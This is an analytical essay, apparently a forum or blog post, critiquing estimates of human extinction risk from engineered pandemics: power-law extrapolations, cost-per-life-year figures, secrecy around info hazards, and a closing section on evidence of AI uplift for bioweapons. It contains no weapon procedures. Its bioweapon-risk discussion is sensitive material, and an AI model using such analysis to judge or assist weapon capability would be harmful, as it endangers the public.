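For the cost of prevention, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a World Bank estimate that bringing human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 to $3.4 billion a year and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. They priced a century of this at $250 billion. They assumed that it would remove only 1 per cent of the extinction risk, since attackers would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical defences. Extinction would cost 10¹⁶ years of life, or 10 billion people living for a million years. With the survey's 2 per cent, the cost per year of life is:

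**$250 billion / (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01) = $0.125**

Rich countries often pay up to $100,000 for a year of healthy life. Before Thorstad's correction for background risk, even the worst case of $1,600 looks cheap by that standard, so the choice between the three methods hardly affects the decision.

That changes when Millett and Snyder-Beattie discount the future at 5 per cent a year, which removes nearly all the value of distant generations. The cost is then $1,300 to $52,000 with the survey, $190,000 to $500,000 with past attacks and wars, and $330,000 to $16 million with laboratory research. The first is acceptable at $100,000 per year of life and the other two aren't. These costs imply that the spending breaks even at a risk of about 1 in 4,000 per century. (The article gives the threshold as 0.0001 per year, or about 1 in 100 per century, which doesn't fit its own costs and may be a slip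 for "per century".)

As with Shulman and Thornley's biosecurity measures, the spending might be worthwhile even if the extinction risk were zero. The 1918 influenza killed more than 50 million people. If a pandemic like that happened once a century and better health systems prevented a fifth of these pandemics, they would save an expected 10 million lives per century. If each life saved means 50 more years of life, the spending costs $500 per year of life, with no discounting. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's cost table leaves out this benefit because it includes disasters that kill up to 100,000 people and extinction, but nothing in between.

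The assumed 1 per cent reduction is also a guess, and some work on biosecurity may increase the danger. Peeter Laas, a gene technologist who advised an EU member state, commented on Thorstad's post that keeping dangerous agents in laboratories to develop defences does the most to raise the risk from them. Jeff Kaufman, who takes the risk of a catastrophic attack much more seriously than Laas does, agreed that the typical biosecurity measure has probably made people less safe. This objection applies much less to better hospitals than to work on the agents themselves.

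People repeat the resulting costs without mentioning these assumptions. For example, Effective Altruism New Zealand compares a range of $0.13 to $1,600 for pandemic work with $128 to $158 for GiveWell's charities. It calls the figures highly speculative, but the pandemic range counts people who may live over the next million years, while GiveWell's mainly counts people alive now.

### Extending the record to everyone

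Only one of the 42 bioterrorist incidents on Millett and Snyder-Beattie's list killed anybody, and it killed five people. The deadliest biological attack they describe, by Japan in China, started an outbreak that killed about 30,000. Their extrapolation reaches 5 billion deaths, more than 160,000 times as many. It assumes that the power law's exponent, a, stays the same over that whole range. The result is very sensitive to a, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the estimated chance of 5 billion deaths ninefold.

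The formula also assumes that every attack kills at least one person. If it counted only deadly bioterrorist attacks, of which there was one in about 42 years, the estimate for terrorism would fall roughly fortyfold. The estimate for wars would probably rise. If the smallest war in the records killed 1,000 people rather than one, the chance that a war kills 5 billion is 17 times higher than the original estimate.

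Grilo thinks that power laws usually overstate the chance of the very largest events. *Can a war cause human extinction?* discusses a power law from the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, which gives a 3 in 10,000 chance that any given war kills at least 8 billion people. Grilo used 111 models to make his own estimate for war and got an astronomically low probability, as he did when he applied the same method to terrorist attacks. He repeated the analysis in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* with records going back to 1400 and reached the same conclusion.

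*Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* finds, contrary to its author's expectation, that past epidemics do not rule out extinction. The paper fits a power law to epidemic deaths from 1500 to 2023, using smaller and smaller sets of the worst years. The result depends almost entirely on how many years it includes.

| Years included: epidemics killed at least this share of humanity | Annual chance of extinction |
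|---|---|
| 0.202% | 0.0206% |
| 1.31% | 0.0823% |
| 7.30% | 0.0000976% |
| 7.39% | 0.00107% |
| 10.1% (two years only) | 1.46 × 10⁻³⁴ |

The second row implies a risk of almost 8 per cent per century, more than twice Ord's figure for engineered pandemics. That rate can't be right for natural disease, because humanity would then have had about a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of lasting 2,000 centuries. Grilo doesn't trust the last row either, because it is based on two data points.

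The figures for the worst years are doubtful as well. Grilo calculated that epidemics killed 10.3 per cent of humanity in 1520 by multiplying the recorded deaths by about 16, because he assumed that records from that time include only about 6 per cent of deaths. He borrowed this correction from his work on war deaths. One commenter pointed out that many of those who died in the 1500s were people in the Americas meeting Old World diseases for the first time, and no population that large is now cut off from the rest of the world. Another had found that a power law with a cut-off fitted the same records well and implied that extreme pandemics were much less likely. Grilo's guess for the annual extinction risk from natural pandemics is below 10⁻¹⁰, far lower than most of his fits imply.

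### If technology breaks the trend

Records of past attacks can't include attacks made with tools that don't exist yet. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that their historical models leave out the main source of future risk, which is technology that would let many more people build advanced weapons.

In *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, Kaufman argues for worrying about attacks unlike any in the past. Laas had argued that a lone attacker would cause no more than a regional incident, because the Soviet Union needed tons of material and an elaborate way of spreading it. Kaufman replied that a contagious disease spreads itself, so a small release could infect most of the world.

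Thorstad cites specialists who think fears about amateur biology are exaggerated. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, answered that Ord's estimate covers the whole century, and that today's evidence can't rule out amateur biology being far more dangerous in 2085 than it was in 2023. Grilo accepted the point but added that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too. He suggested comparing the number of laboratory accidents with the falling cost of reading DNA, then projecting both forwards, which would at least give people something to check.

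Ord's figure requires a break in the trend: a would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.26, assuming one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks that kill 5 billion people lead to extinction. An attack ten times as deadly would then be only 1.8 times as rare, instead of 3.2 times. If attacks also became ten times as frequent, a would have to fall only to about 0.36. Neither change is absurd over a century of rapid progress, but nobody has shown that either is likely.

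Thorstad claims that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. Commenters replied that he had cited only two papers, with seven authors in total, and a panel of four. Their complaint is fair, and the median estimate from biorisk experts in the tournament was only about a third of Ord's. But that sample was also small and unrepresentative, so the balance of expert opinion is unclear.

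### Secret evidence

A sceptic who asks how anyone could make such a weapon often gets no answer. Thorstad writes that he has had a hard time getting effective altruists to tell him what the threat is supposed to be. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish describe how discussion shuts down when someone says "Info hazard!", meaning that the information itself could do harm, and nobody can explain why because the explanation might be dangerous too.

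The case for this secrecy is strong, because nobody could take back a published plan. But someone who wrongly believed a plan would work would have the same reason to keep quiet, so silence is not evidence that the danger is real.

An outsider can still give some weight to an expert's word. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a workable route to extinction exists. Suppose also that an expert who has seen the secret evidence would report such a route 90 per cent of the time if it existed and 10 per cent of the time if it didn't. If he reports one, her estimate should rise to about 0.9 per cent. Matching reports from nine more experts who have seen only the same evidence should raise it much less than nine independent reports would, because all the experts may be making the same mistake.

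Secrecy can distort the public evidence in both directions. Reasons why a weapon would fail are usually safe to publish. For example, Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* lists nine factors that laboratory professionals say make biological weapons rare. Reasons why a weapon would succeed are more likely to stay private, so the public case for the danger may be weaker than the private one. But fewer people can criticise a private argument, so its mistakes may last longer.

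A government could partly remedy this by asking scientists with security clearance, including some who are initially sceptical, to read the secret arguments, then publish their probabilities and say at which step they disagree. Outsiders would have to trust the choice of panel, and its members would still be guessing about something unprecedented, but the panel could at least spot a plan that wouldn't work.

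Much of the dispute doesn't involve secret information. Gryphon's thousand-page report on laboratory risks was public. Researchers could also openly study whether isolated communities would survive a pandemic and rebuild. Ord says that Aum Shinrikyo wanted to destroy humanity, as do Millett and Snyder-Beattie, while Thorstad says the research record shows that it didn't. Historians could settle that disagreement without classified information.

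Some defences can also be judged without knowing which disease they will be needed against. Snyder-Beattie has since told 80,000 Hours that governments should stockpile enough equipment to protect everyone from respiratory infection. If each person's equipment cost $10 and lasted 20 years, it would cost 50 cents per person per year. An official could check whether the equipment stops ordinary infections without seeing any secret research.

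### What the evidence on AI assistance measures

AI could weaken the historical trend by giving more people the skills to make a weapon. Dario Amodei worries that if many people have an easy way to kill millions, one of them will eventually use it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that such warnings rest on limited evidence, since nobody has yet carried out an attack of this kind using AI. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes three ways future systems might help: identifying dangerous viruses, teaching laboratory skills and planning an attack.

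Researchers tested the second kind in a randomised trial with 153 novices, published in 2026. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, while the other could use only the internet. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the full set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful source.

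This is reassuring about the models and novices tested, but the percentages represent only about four successes in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, a rough calculation is consistent with AI having nearly tripled the completion rate or cut it by three-quarters. The models were also more than a year old by the autumn of 2026, and the trial didn't test how much AI helps trained biologists.

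In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Companies use such thresholds to decide which precautions they need, not to estimate the probability of an attack, let alone of extinction.

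Forecasts are more relevant to extinction risk because they at least concern deaths. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts for the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power law for terrorism, assuming one attack a year, also gives about a 0.3 per cent chance of an attack that kills 100,000. This agreement doesn't confirm either estimate, because one comes from expert opinion and the other from a crude formula.

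An epidemic that kills 100,000 people leaves more than 99.99 per cent of humanity alive. On the same power law, 1 in 224 such epidemics would kill 5 billion people, and a tenth of those larger epidemics would lead to extinction. Even if the chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 is 1.5 per cent a year, the experts' higher figure, the extinction risk is about 0.07 per cent per century, a fiftieth of Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. To reach Ord's estimate, about 1 in 45 of the epidemics that kill 100,000 would have to end humanity, and novices' performance in a laboratory is not evidence about whether that many would.
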